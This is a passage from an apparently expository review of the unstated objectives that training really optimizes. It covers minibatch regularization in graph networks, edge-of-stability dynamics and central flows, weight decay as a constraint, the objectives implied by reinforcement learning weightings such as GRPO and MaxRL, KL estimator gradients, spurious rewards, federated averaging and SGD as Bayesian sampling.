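A graph network makes predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the products in a shop, using information from neighbouring nodes. Training on a random subset of nodes cuts many of the links in the graph and so changes the predictions. In *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026) derive a modified loss to describe what is "actually optimized" in this case. It replaces the loss on the full graph with the average loss on the sampled pieces, and adds a penalty on the variance of the minibatch gradients to the usual penalty on the average gradient.

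To separate the two, they trained a network on a large product graph in three ways. The first used the full graph. The second computed gradients on the sampled pieces but combined them into a single update, which removes the variance penalty. The third made a separate update for each piece.

| Training | Test accuracy with SGD | Test accuracy with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | 72.0% | 80.1% |
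| Sampled pieces, one combined update | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| Sampled pieces, separate updates | 77.7% | 83.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling needs both departures to perform well. The SGD results fit this conclusion, although separate updates also mean more updates per epoch, which could account for some of the gain. The Adam results don't fit it well, since changing the loss produced nearly all of the improvement and the further difference from the variance penalty was within the margin of error. Their formula is for SGD, and they acknowledge a gap between the theory and Adam.

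"The stated loss" is also ambiguous for graph networks, because a paper may state the loss on the full graph while the training code evaluates only the losses on sampled pieces of it.

### How far the formulas reach

All of these formulas keep only the first correction. Barrett and Dherin note that the full series of corrections generally diverges, so it does not give an exact modified loss. Even for a quadratic loss, the series converges only while the learning rate times the curvature is below 1, although gradient descent converges while this product is below 2. When the product is between 1 and 2, each step crosses the minimum. A smooth flow along a line can't cross a stationary point, so no modified loss can reproduce these steps. For L = w²/2 and a learning rate of 1.5, a step multiplies w by −0.5, while gradient flow on the first-order modified loss multiplies it by about 0.07 over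 the same time.

Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, finds that existing flows miss the oscillations and instability of gradient descent, and derives new flows to capture them. The new flows can involve complex numbers. At large learning rates, sharpness helps explain this behavior.

The guarantees are also limited in time. Cattaneo and colleagues bound the distance between Adam and its approximating flow by a constant times the square of the learning rate, but the constant depends on how long training lasts. For a fixed learning rate, the bound may therefore be of little use for predicting where a long run ends up.

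### Can a function that nobody computes be an objective?

Ordinary training code never evaluates the modified loss. Barrett and Dherin nevertheless describe gradient descent as an algorithm that "effectively optimizes a modified loss", and Ziyin and colleagues say that the effective entropy reveals "what the system is implicitly optimizing". Their case is that the modified loss describes the path of training more accurately than the stated loss does and predicts which of many equally good solutions training will reach, and that adding its extra terms to the stated loss can reproduce the benefits of larger steps.

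The fact that nobody computes the unstated loss is a weak reason to reject the view that training minimizes it. A ball rolling into a valley moves towards lower potential energy without any calculation. A gradient descent update doesn't even use the value of the stated loss, only its gradient.

A better objection is that the modified loss depends on choosing gradient flow as the standard of comparison. The same steps are exactly gradient descent on L with step size η and approximately gradient flow on L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². Training on the modified loss with the same learning rate would produce steps that follow yet another modified loss. The mathematics therefore doesn't establish that training really minimizes the modified loss rather than L.

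The proponents have a stronger case with SGD on data that the model can't fit exactly. In the example with two minibatches, the process settles around 0.770, not at the 0.75 one would predict from the stated loss alone. This departure is regular, unlike a chess player's blunders. But the shift shrinks with the learning rate, which practitioners usually lower during training. If the modified loss is the objective, then the objective moves back towards the stated loss during the run.

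## Step sizes that limit curvature: the edge of stability

A modified loss describes gradient descent well only while the learning rate is small compared with the curvature. In full-batch training of ordinary networks, this usually stops being true partway through the run. The learning rate then limits how sharply the loss can curve at the points training visits.

The limit on the curvature is 2/η, the same as for a quadratic loss. On the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With η = 0.02, the limit is 100. If S is 99, the factor is −0.98, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks. If S is 101, the factor is −1.02, so x still changes sign but grows to about seven times its original size after 100 steps.

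One might guess that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured it and found something else. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, for reasons they could not explain. When it crossed 2/η, the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss spiked, as the bowl would predict. But training didn't diverge. The sharpness stayed at 2/η or slightly above it, while the loss went up and down from step to step and fell over longer stretches. They named this regime the edge of stability, and they found it in fully connected and convolutional image classifiers and in a small language model. (With cross-entropy, the sharpness typically drops again at the end of training, as the classifier becomes very confident.)

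They also cut the learning rate in the middle of a run, at step 6,000, from 2/200 to 2/300, which raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit, so the learning rate had been limiting it.

Staying below the limit is possible but slow. Training VGG, a standard image classifier, this way would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

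### How the oscillation corrects itself

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why training doesn't diverge. The two-parameter loss ½sx² − s shows the mechanism. The curvature along x is s, and the term −s makes the loss fall as s grows, which models the rising sharpness of real networks. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηs and adds η(1 − x²/2) to s. The table shows a run with η = 0.02, so the limit on s is again 100.

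| Step (approximate) | Size of x | Curvature s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 160 | 1.4 | 103 |
| 190 | 5.2 | 100 |
| 220 | 1.2 | 96.7 |

At first x is tiny, so s rises slowly past 100 and the oscillation along x starts to grow. Once x exceeds √2 (about 1.41), the quantity 1 − x²/2 is negative and each step lowers s. The oscillation keeps growing until s falls back to 100, then shrinks. When x falls below 1.41, s rises again and the cycle repeats.

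A network's sharpness changes as its parameters change. Damian and colleagues show that an oscillation of size x along the sharpest direction adds ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss. Gradient descent moves against this sum, so a large oscillation pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. Standard analyses miss this effect because they treat the loss as quadratic, with the same curvature everywhere.

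From this they conclude that gradient descent "implicitly solves" the problem of minimizing L under the constraint that the sharpness is at most 2/η. Their theorem shows only that the steps stay close to those of projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest point satisfying the constraint. It assumes that reducing the loss keeps raising the sharpness and that only one direction is unstable, whereas real networks often have several. Projected gradient descent also isn't guaranteed to reach the lowest loss that the constraint allows.

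### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handle several unstable directions by ignoring the individual oscillations and modelling their average. With one unstable direction, the averaged parameters follow

dw/dt = −η( ∇L + ½σ²∇S ),

where S is now the sharpness of the network's loss and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Below the limit, σ² is zero and this is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, σ² takes the one value that stops the sharpness from rising further. In the two-parameter example this value is 2, which makes the average of 1 − x²/2 equal to zero and holds s at 100. The result is equivalent to following the gradient of the stated loss after removing the part that would raise the sharpness past 2/η.

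The central flow predicts real runs well. In one experiment, a vision transformer (a type of image classifier) reached the curvature limit at around step 2,900. From then on, gradient flow moved further and further from the actual parameters, while the central flow stayed close to them. The central flow also predicted the average size of the oscillations in each of three unstable directions. Barrett and Dherin's modified flow fails in this regime.

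Cohen and Damian's group calls its derivation informal. The derivation assumes that the sharpness stops at 2/η, as experiments show, and works out what follows. Its predictions cover only full-batch training, and they get worse at large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. Taking the flow as given, the group does prove that the stated loss never rises along it. The loss is therefore close to a Lyapunov function, which falls along every path of a process until the process comes to rest, even where the path is not the steepest way down.

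### Deriving the limit instead of assuming it

Several papers from 2026 try to derive the limit from the dynamics. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) treat two consecutive parameter settings as the ends of a rod and track its midpoint and length. They prove that on a bowl-shaped loss the rod shrinks when the curvature is below 2/η and grows when it is above. If the loss flattens away from the centre in a particular way, the rod settles at a finite length. On neural networks, their model is about as accurate as the central flow.

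In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) argues that the original Rod Flow misses the self-stabilization that begins when a network's sharpness reaches the limit of 2/η, and that the central flow is hard to simulate. His model tracks the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The size grows at a rate equal to the sharpness minus 2/η, and the model takes the gradient at the centre to be the average of the gradients at the oscillation's two ends. The sharpness can exceed 2/η in this model but is drawn back to it, which reproduces the early overshoots that the central flow smooths away. Marion does not claim that his derivation applies to every loss, and it does not apply to a bowl-shaped loss, which has no flatter region.

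Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, asks when the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. He splits the loss into a steep valley and a weak slope along its floor, then lets the slope go to zero. He doesn't take the learning rate to zero because that would remove the limit on sharpness. In his limit, gradient descent moves at three separate speeds: the parameters jump across the valley at every step, the size of the jumps rises and falls more slowly, and the movement along the floor, which follows the central flow, is slowest. He says the argument is a formal calculation, not a theorem. It also assumes that the limiting path never exceeds the permitted sharpness, and he notes that this assumption fails for some artificial losses, making the prediction wrong.

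Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, connect the models through a function of two parameter settings, w and w′, which Litman had introduced earlier that year:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

A revised Rod Flow, which corrects an error in the original, describes gradient descent using a single function of two quantities, the midpoint between two alternating parameter settings and the half-distance between them. The flow moves the midpoint downhill on this function and the half-distance uphill. The function's stationary points are the places where gradient descent either stops or jumps back and forth between two settings. Averaging over the slower rise and fall of the oscillation as well gives the central flow. Training doesn't minimize the function that generates its motion, because it climbs in half of the variables.

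Full proofs exist mainly for special cases. For example, *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that training on a simple function designed for the paper ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

### Minibatches and other optimizers

With SGD, the sharpness of the full loss usually levels off below 2/η, and it levels off lower with smaller minibatches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, find that a different quantity, batch sharpness, settles at 2/η. To compute it, they measure the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that loss's gradient, then average over minibatches, giving more weight to those with larger gradients.

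Minibatch noise, as well as curvature, can make SGD oscillate. To tell the two causes apart, Andreyev and Beneventano suddenly raised the learning rate or reduced the minibatch size. If noise alone drives the oscillation, the oscillation grows a little and then settles. If curvature drives it, the parameters leave the region and the loss surges. The loss surged only when the change came after batch sharpness reached 2/η. SGD therefore has a curvature limit too, but the limit depends on how the losses of different minibatches vary and cannot be found from the curvature of the stated loss on the full data alone.

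Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, tested how exactly the limit holds for other update rules. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimizers at five learning rates each, and divided the measured sharpness by the limit theory predicts for each optimizer.

| Optimizer | Typical sharpness as a multiple of the predicted limit |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, lowest to highest learning rate | 0.90 to 1.62 |
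| Adam | 0.96 |
| AdamW | 0.97 |
| AdaGrad, highest learning rate | 21.07 |

The excess for plain gradient descent matters most for the central flow, which holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. Both the excess and the flow's error grow with the learning rate. Lee and Lee propose measuring curvature along the optimizer's step, since this need not be the sharpest direction. Their measure is the share of a step's expected improvement that curvature cancels, so at a value of 1 the step leaves the loss unchanged. Its typical value stayed at or below about 1 for all the optimizers, which suggests that the edge-of-stability regime is real but that a fixed limit on sharpness describes it only approximately.

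### A limit on the search or part of the aim?

In the central flow, the learning rate sets the speed and, separately, the boundary of the region in which training may lower the loss. Someone who thinks the stated loss is the objective can treat this boundary as a restriction on how training minimizes that loss, like a compute budget. The boundary can also be built into an unstated loss that equals L where the sharpness is at most 2/η and is infinite elsewhere. This function has the same minimum as the constrained problem, and the two descriptions predict the same path.

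The behaviour inside the region gives the stated-loss view some support. If training minimised sharpness as well as loss, one would expect it to accept a slightly higher loss in exchange for lower sharpness, even far from the limit. In these experiments, the sharpness mostly rises until it reaches the limit. The strength of the sharpness penalty, ½σ², is zero before that point and afterwards varies over time to hold the sharpness in place. No fixed weighting of loss against sharpness would reproduce this, whereas the penalty on squared gradients has a fixed weight of η/4.

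The stated loss alone doesn't determine which regions training will pass through, because that also depends on the learning rate. Gradient flow took the VGG network to a peak sharpness of about 2,228, while the sharpness limit at a learning rate of 0.16 is 12.5.

### Weight decay as a constraint

Weight decay can also confine training to a region, and the proofs of this are stronger. Under plain SGD, weight decay amounts to a squared-norm penalty, but it works differently when the optimizer limits the size of its updates. For example, if each step moves a weight by η in the direction opposite its gradient, regardless of the gradient's size, and also shrinks the weight by ηλ times its value, then with λ = 0.1 the shrinkage at a value of 10 is η. This is enough to cancel an outward push from the gradient, so the weight can't settle beyond 10.

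| Value with the lowest stated loss | Result with a penalty, loss ½(w − target)² + 0.05w² | Result with sign updates and decay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.64 | 4 |
| 20 | 18.18 | 10 |

The penalty moves both answers towards zero. Sign updates with decay don't change the first answer, except for a small oscillation caused by the step size, and they stop the second at the boundary.

Adam also limits the size of its updates. AdamW is the version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, and *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) proves that it can converge only to points that satisfy the standard conditions for a minimum of the loss under a cap on the largest absolute weight. Muon, a newer optimizer used for language models, updates each weight matrix as a whole. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that Muon with weight decay λ minimizes the loss while keeping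 each matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, at or below 1/λ.

Both optimizers work roughly like the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly finds the boundary point furthest in the direction of the negative gradient and moves part of the way towards it. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) reports a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that Muon matches this method exactly. The cap comes from weight decay. Without it, the Muon problem is unconstrained, and *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the spectral norms then drift upwards during training.

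Bounded updates and weight decay are enough to keep the weights inside a region, but the Muon paper points out that they don't guarantee that training reaches the lowest loss within it. Whether it does depends on how the optimizer chooses its updates. The AdamW result also describes where a run would end if it converged, and developers usually stop training language models before then.

Unlike the limit on sharpness, these caps don't depend on the shape of the loss, and lowering the learning rate doesn't loosen them. Whether weight decay belongs in the objective depends on the update rule as well as the loss, because weight decay acts as a penalty under SGD and as a cap under AdamW or Muon.

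## Objectives implied by the update rule: reinforcement learning and federated averaging

Like step size, the way the training code builds each update can introduce an unstated objective. Sometimes a short calculation gives this objective exactly. We average the update over its random choices and look for a function whose gradient equals that average, though there may be none because some updates are not the gradient of any function. The simplest case is oversampling a training example, which in effect gives it more weight in the loss. Reinforcement learning and federated learning provide less obvious cases.

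### Learning from right and wrong answers

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics. The model samples several answers to a question, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely. The usual statement of the objective is the expected reward. For one question this is p, the probability that the model answers correctly. (The reward may itself be a proxy for what the developers want.)

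Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write the update for one question as

w ← w + η × the average of Zᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ) over the M sampled answers,

where π(yᵢ) is the model's probability of giving answer yᵢ and Zᵢ is a weight computed from the rewards. Designers usually justify their choice of weights as a way to reduce noise. Davis and Recht show that for several popular algorithms, the choice also fixes an objective: the average update is the gradient of h(p) for some increasing function h.

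The oldest of these algorithms, REINFORCE, sets Z to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average update is therefore the sum of π(y)∇log π(y) over the correct answers. Since ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), each term is ∇π(y), and the sum is ∇p, the gradient of p itself.

Rejection sampling keeps only the correct answers and averages the gradient over them. Dividing by the number of correct answers instead of the number sampled makes the update larger by a factor of about 1/p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. The result, ∇p/p, is the gradient of log p.

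GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method for training reasoning models, subtracts the mean reward of the sampled answers from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so with many samples the average update is close to ∇p/√(p(1−p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, and the learning rate can absorb the factor of 2.

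The slope of h is the weight that each method puts on a question:

| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO | arcsin √p | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |

Only the ratios within a row matter. Rejection sampling gives five times as much weight to a question the model gets right 10% of the time as to one it gets right 50% of the time. GRPO gives the harder question 1.67 times as much weight, but it gives the same extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right.

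The last two rows assume many samples per question. With only two, GRPO makes no update when both answers are right or both are wrong. When they differ, the right answer gets weight 1 and the wrong one −1, and the average update over all cases is exactly ∇p, as with REINFORCE. The number of samples per question therefore changes GRPO's objective as well as the noise in its updates.

### When the choice of h matters

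For a single question, every increasing h has the same maximum. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would maximize all these objectives. Davis and Recht therefore call them closely related and see no reason to prefer any h to p itself.

The choice of objective matters when getting better at some questions makes the model worse at others. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of question apart, the answer is A for 80% of the questions and B for the other 20%, and the model answers A with probability q. The objectives of REINFORCE and GRPO are both highest at q = 1, which gets 80% of the questions right. The average of log p, where p is the probability of answering a question correctly, is highest at q = 0.8. The model then gets only 68% right but still answers B one time in five.

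*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that log p is nevertheless the principled choice, because it corresponds to maximum likelihood, the standard objective of supervised learning. It expands log p as a series,

log p = −(1−p) − (1−p)²/2 − (1−p)³/3 − …,

and shows that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Its own method, MaxRL, divides by the number of correct answers, as rejection sampling does. With N samples, the average update is exactly the gradient of the first N terms. A question with p = 0.1 gets a weight of 1 when N = 1, about 8.1 when N = 16, and close to 10 when N is very large. (The version used in the experiments also subtracts the mean reward, which leaves N − 1 terms.) Extra samples reduce the noise in REINFORCE, while in MaxRL they also move the objective closer to log p.

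MaxRL generally did better than GRPO in the experiments. On a maze task with a million training mazes, it did better with 16 samples per maze than GRPO did with 128. When the researchers trained a small model repeatedly on a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO peaked after about 10 epochs, and MaxRL overtook it at around 30. With two larger models, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks. Its clearest advantage was in the chance of finding at least one correct answer in many attempts, as one might expect from an objective that preserves minority answers. These results give a practical reason to care about the choice of h, although Davis and Recht expect the best choice to depend on the task.

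### The gradient of the wrong penalty

The stated objective of GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This penalty is the KL divergence, the average of log r over the trained model's own outputs, where r is the trained model's probability for an output divided by the reference model's. Code estimates it from samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares several estimates, including

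k₁ = log r, k₂ = ½(log r)², and k₃ = 1/r − 1 + log r.

On average, k₁ and k₃ equal the KL divergence, but k₂ does not. Training uses the gradient of the penalty, however, and an estimate with the right average value can have the wrong average gradient. Changing the parameters changes both r for each output and how often the model produces that output. Code that differentiates the estimate on a fixed set of samples misses the second effect.

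Suppose a model picks one of two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5. Each slope below is the rate at which the penalty rises as the probability of the first token grows.

| Quantity | Average value | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| True KL divergence | 0.368 | 2.20 |
| k₁ | 0.368 | 0 |
| k₂ | 0.285 | 2.20 |
| k₃ | 0.368 | 4.44 |

Differentiating k₁ gives a gradient that is zero on average, so it imposes no penalty on average. Differentiating k₃ gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, which averages over the reference model's outputs. Only k₂ gives the gradient of the intended KL penalty, although its value is a biased estimate of that penalty.

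According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty is traditionally subtracted from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. Subtracting k₁ from the reward works because the reward only multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that k₃ gives a biased gradient in either place, and that some of the most popular implementations, including those of GRPO, put it in the loss. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work that recommends k₂ for this reason. Even k₂ does not fully solve the problem for long answers, because differentiating the estimate token by token ignores the influence of early tokens on later ones.

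This is a problem for the view that the objective is whatever function the code differentiates. In the k₁ case, the code includes a penalty whose average value is correct but which, on average, has no effect on training.

### Rewards from a coin toss

If rewards are random, the expected reward is the same whatever the model answers. The stated objective is then flat, and the average update is zero for each of the weighting schemes above. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, by training it using GRPO with a reward that was 1 or 0 with equal probability. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse.

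Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which the derivation of arcsin √p leaves out. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops it from increasing a token's probability once that probability passes a limit, typically 1.2 times its value when the model produced the batch. A token that starts at 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, while one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it because its limit would be 1.08. Shao and colleagues calculate that clipping makes the average update nonzero, and argue that it strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

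One such habit in Qwen was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in up to 95.6% after training with random rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without code 28.0% of the time. Making the model begin by announcing that it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, their main runs no longer showed the gain, but accuracy in other runs without clipping rose or fell depending on the random seed. In their revised abstract from February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation and say that gains from random rewards need not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

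Others questioned the size of the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized the starting accuracies reported in this paper and similar ones. According to *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's review of the paper, the starting accuracy may have been 64.3% instead of 49.4%. On that baseline, random rewards would have added only about 6.5 points. Oertell and colleagues could not reproduce a consistent improvement and sometimes saw reasoning get worse.

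Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found no meaningful gain from random rewards on newly generated calculations and concludes that training helps Qwen retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces this retrieval to particular layers of the network, but it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as contaminated, which assumes much of what is in dispute.

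Chen, Li and colleagues disputed both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025). In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. A distilled Llama model also improved without clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded at around step 150.

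The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal's pushes cancel out on average, so a much smaller push in a consistent direction could matter more over many steps. The gains in runs without clipping are better evidence. Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models, which produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by mistake. This could explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve, because in this account the average signal in favour of correct answers is zero for every model.

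In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it was trained on. They took two checkpoints of the same OLMo model, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more task-focused data. They trained both on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards, then tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. Over 16 runs, the later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 points from the earlier checkpoint's answers, while the earlier one gained 0.6. With the later checkpoint's answers, the later and earlier checkpoints gained 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. Neither leaked test questions nor the quality of the sampled answers can explain the difference between the checkpoints.

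The runs also varied widely. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy, and its best run ended at 80%, although the group gained only 4.5 points on average. A model that starts so low can gain far more than it can lose, so random movement could raise its average accuracy even if the average update were zero. The gain would then come from noise and the low starting point rather than a hidden objective. The cause remains unsettled, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that the earlier studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

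### Averaging over unequal clients

The mismatch between the stated loss and the actual objective is clearer in federated learning, which trains a shared model on data that stay on separate devices, called clients. In each round, every client starts from the shared model, takes some gradient steps on its own data, and sends the change to a server. In the standard method, FedAvg, the server adds the average of these changes to the shared model. Clients often take different numbers of steps because some have more data or faster hardware.

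Suppose two clients have the losses x²/2 and (x − 10)²/2. The stated objective is the average of the two, which is lowest at x = 5. In each round, the first client takes one gradient step and the second takes three, both with a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from x, the first client ends at 0.9x and the second at 0.729x + 2.71. The server averages these to get 0.8145x + 1.355, which equals x only at about 7.30, so training converges there no matter how many rounds it runs.

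Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* that, for small learning rates, FedAvg minimizes a weighted sum of the clients' losses, with each client's weight proportional to its share of the data times its number of local steps. In the example, the weights are ¼ and ¾, which put the minimum at 7.5. In general, the gap between FedAvg's minimum and the stated optimum can be arbitrarily large, and it remains even if the numbers of steps vary randomly from round to round.

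Their correction, FedNova, divides each client's change by its number of steps before averaging:

| Learning rate | FedAvg settles at | FedNova settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.30 | 4.75 |
| 0.01 | 7.48 | 4.97 |
| Approaching 0 | 7.5 | 5 |

The main mismatch is gone, but a small error remains at any fixed learning rate because the second client's later steps start closer to its own minimum and are therefore shorter.

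In this example, the stated objective gave the clients equal weight, but the code in effect gave them unequal weight. Anyone who works through the update can find the discrepancy and fix it, and the same is true of the wrong KL gradient. GRPO's arcsin √p is similar, except that its designers never set out to maximize or avoid it, so they can either change the weights or correct the description. In such cases, the stated objective is a mistaken description of the code.

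The correct description of the objective can also depend on conditions outside the code. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that unreliable connections shift the clients' weights, because the server receives fewer updates from some clients. If half of the second client's messages are lost, its weight halves. With FedNova and a small learning rate, the example would then settle around 3.33 instead of 5. Weng and colleagues correct for this by changing how often the server selects each client.

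## The view that training is inference rather than minimization

The third view holds that the real target of training is a probability for each network that training could produce, so it is a mistake to look for a function that training minimizes. Which network training produces depends on the starting parameters and the order of the data. The probabilities come from Bayesian inference, which treats the parameters as unknown and the data as evidence about them.

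### Prior, posterior and sampling

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters, chosen before seeing any data. A common prior for neural networks is a bell curve centered on zero for each parameter. Each setting of the parameters assigns a probability to the training data. Multiplying the prior by this probability, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior.

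Cross-entropy is a negative log-probability, so a setting with an average loss of L gives n training examples a probability of e^(−nL). The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior times e^(−nL). Suppose two settings are equally likely under the prior and have losses of 0.010 and 0.011. Under the posterior, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second with 1,000 examples and about 22,000 times as likely with 10,000.

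A perfect minimizer would always return the first setting, whereas a sampler draws a setting at random from the posterior and so would sometimes return the second.

### Why SGD hovers

With a constant learning rate, SGD keeps moving around in a noise ball near the minimum, and a calculation with one parameter shows how closely this movement can imitate sampling. Let the loss near its minimum be aw²/2, where a is the curvature. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one example to another, and S the minibatch size. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa and adds noise with variance η²σ²/S. If w has variance V before the step, its variance afterwards is

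(1 − ηa)²V + η²σ²/S.

The first term shrinks the spread and the second restores it. They balance when V is about ησ²/(2aS), provided ηa is small.

With a flat prior, the posterior here is proportional to e^(−naw²/2), a bell curve with variance 1/(na). The two variances are equal when

η = 2S/(nσ²).

With 10,000 examples, minibatches of 100 and σ² = 1, this learning rate is 0.02. The curvature cancels out, so the same rate works for steep and shallow valleys. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) derives the general version and proposes a sampling method that takes little compute, in which SGD runs at the right constant rate and its later positions are treated as approximate draws from the posterior.

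With several parameters, one learning rate has to work for directions with different amounts of noise. Suppose two directions have noise variances of 1 and 100, and the other numbers stay the same. Mandt's formula gives a best single rate of about 0.0004. SGD then has only 2% of the posterior's variance in the quiet direction and twice the posterior's variance in the noisy one. Giving each direction its own rate removes the error if the noise follows a bell curve and is the same everywhere near the minimum, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss is a quadratic bowl. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the spread Mandt and colleagues predicted closely matched the spread they measured.

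These results concern SGD tuned to sample from the posterior. In ordinary training, the noise ball shrinks as practitioners lower the learning rate and vanishes if the model fits every example exactly, but the posterior still has a variance of 1/(na).

Statisticians who want a more accurate sampler use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds artificial noise to every step. As the learning rate approaches zero, this noise dominates the minibatch noise and the distribution approaches the posterior. Theorists often analyse this method as a stand-in for ordinary training. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) does this, and notes that the method's noise, unlike that of plain SGD, is independent and identically distributed.

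### A potential that differs from the loss

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, ask what SGD does when nobody tunes it to match a posterior. They treat it as a continuous random process and assume that the distribution of its parameters approaches a unique steady state. They prove that on the way there, the quantity

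(average of Φ) − (η/2S) × entropy

keeps falling, and that it is lowest at the steady state. Entropy here measures how widely the distribution spreads over parameter settings, unlike the entropic loss of Ziyin and colleagues, which is a function of a single setting. Φ is a potential, which is low where SGD spends most of its time.

Chaudhari and Soatto prove that Φ matches the stated loss only if the minibatch noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. When they match, SGD performs variational inference with a flat prior, a standard way to approximate a posterior by searching for the distribution with the lowest score. For the loss ½(x² + y²), with four times as much noise variance along y as along x, Φ is instead ½(x² + y²/4). The points (1, 0) and (0, 2) then have the same Φ, so SGD visits them equally often, although their losses are 0.5 and 2.

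Real minibatch noise is far from isotropic. In small image classifiers, Chaudhari and Soatto found that almost all of it lay in 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions. The overall distribution of noise strengths hardly changed between 20% of the way through training and the end.

When the noise varies from place to place, the lowest point of Φ can also differ from that of the loss. If the loss is w²/2 and the noise variance is e^w, the noise is weaker at lower w, so SGD spends more time there. The most likely value of w is about −0.09 when η/2S is 0.1, and about −0.01 when it is 0.01. Chaudhari and Soatto say that such shifts grow in proportion to η/S. They also say that Φ depends only on the architecture and the data, but for a fixed loss the two statements can't both be true. In this example, changing the learning rate changes Φ, so Φ is not a hidden objective shared by all runs on the same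 data.

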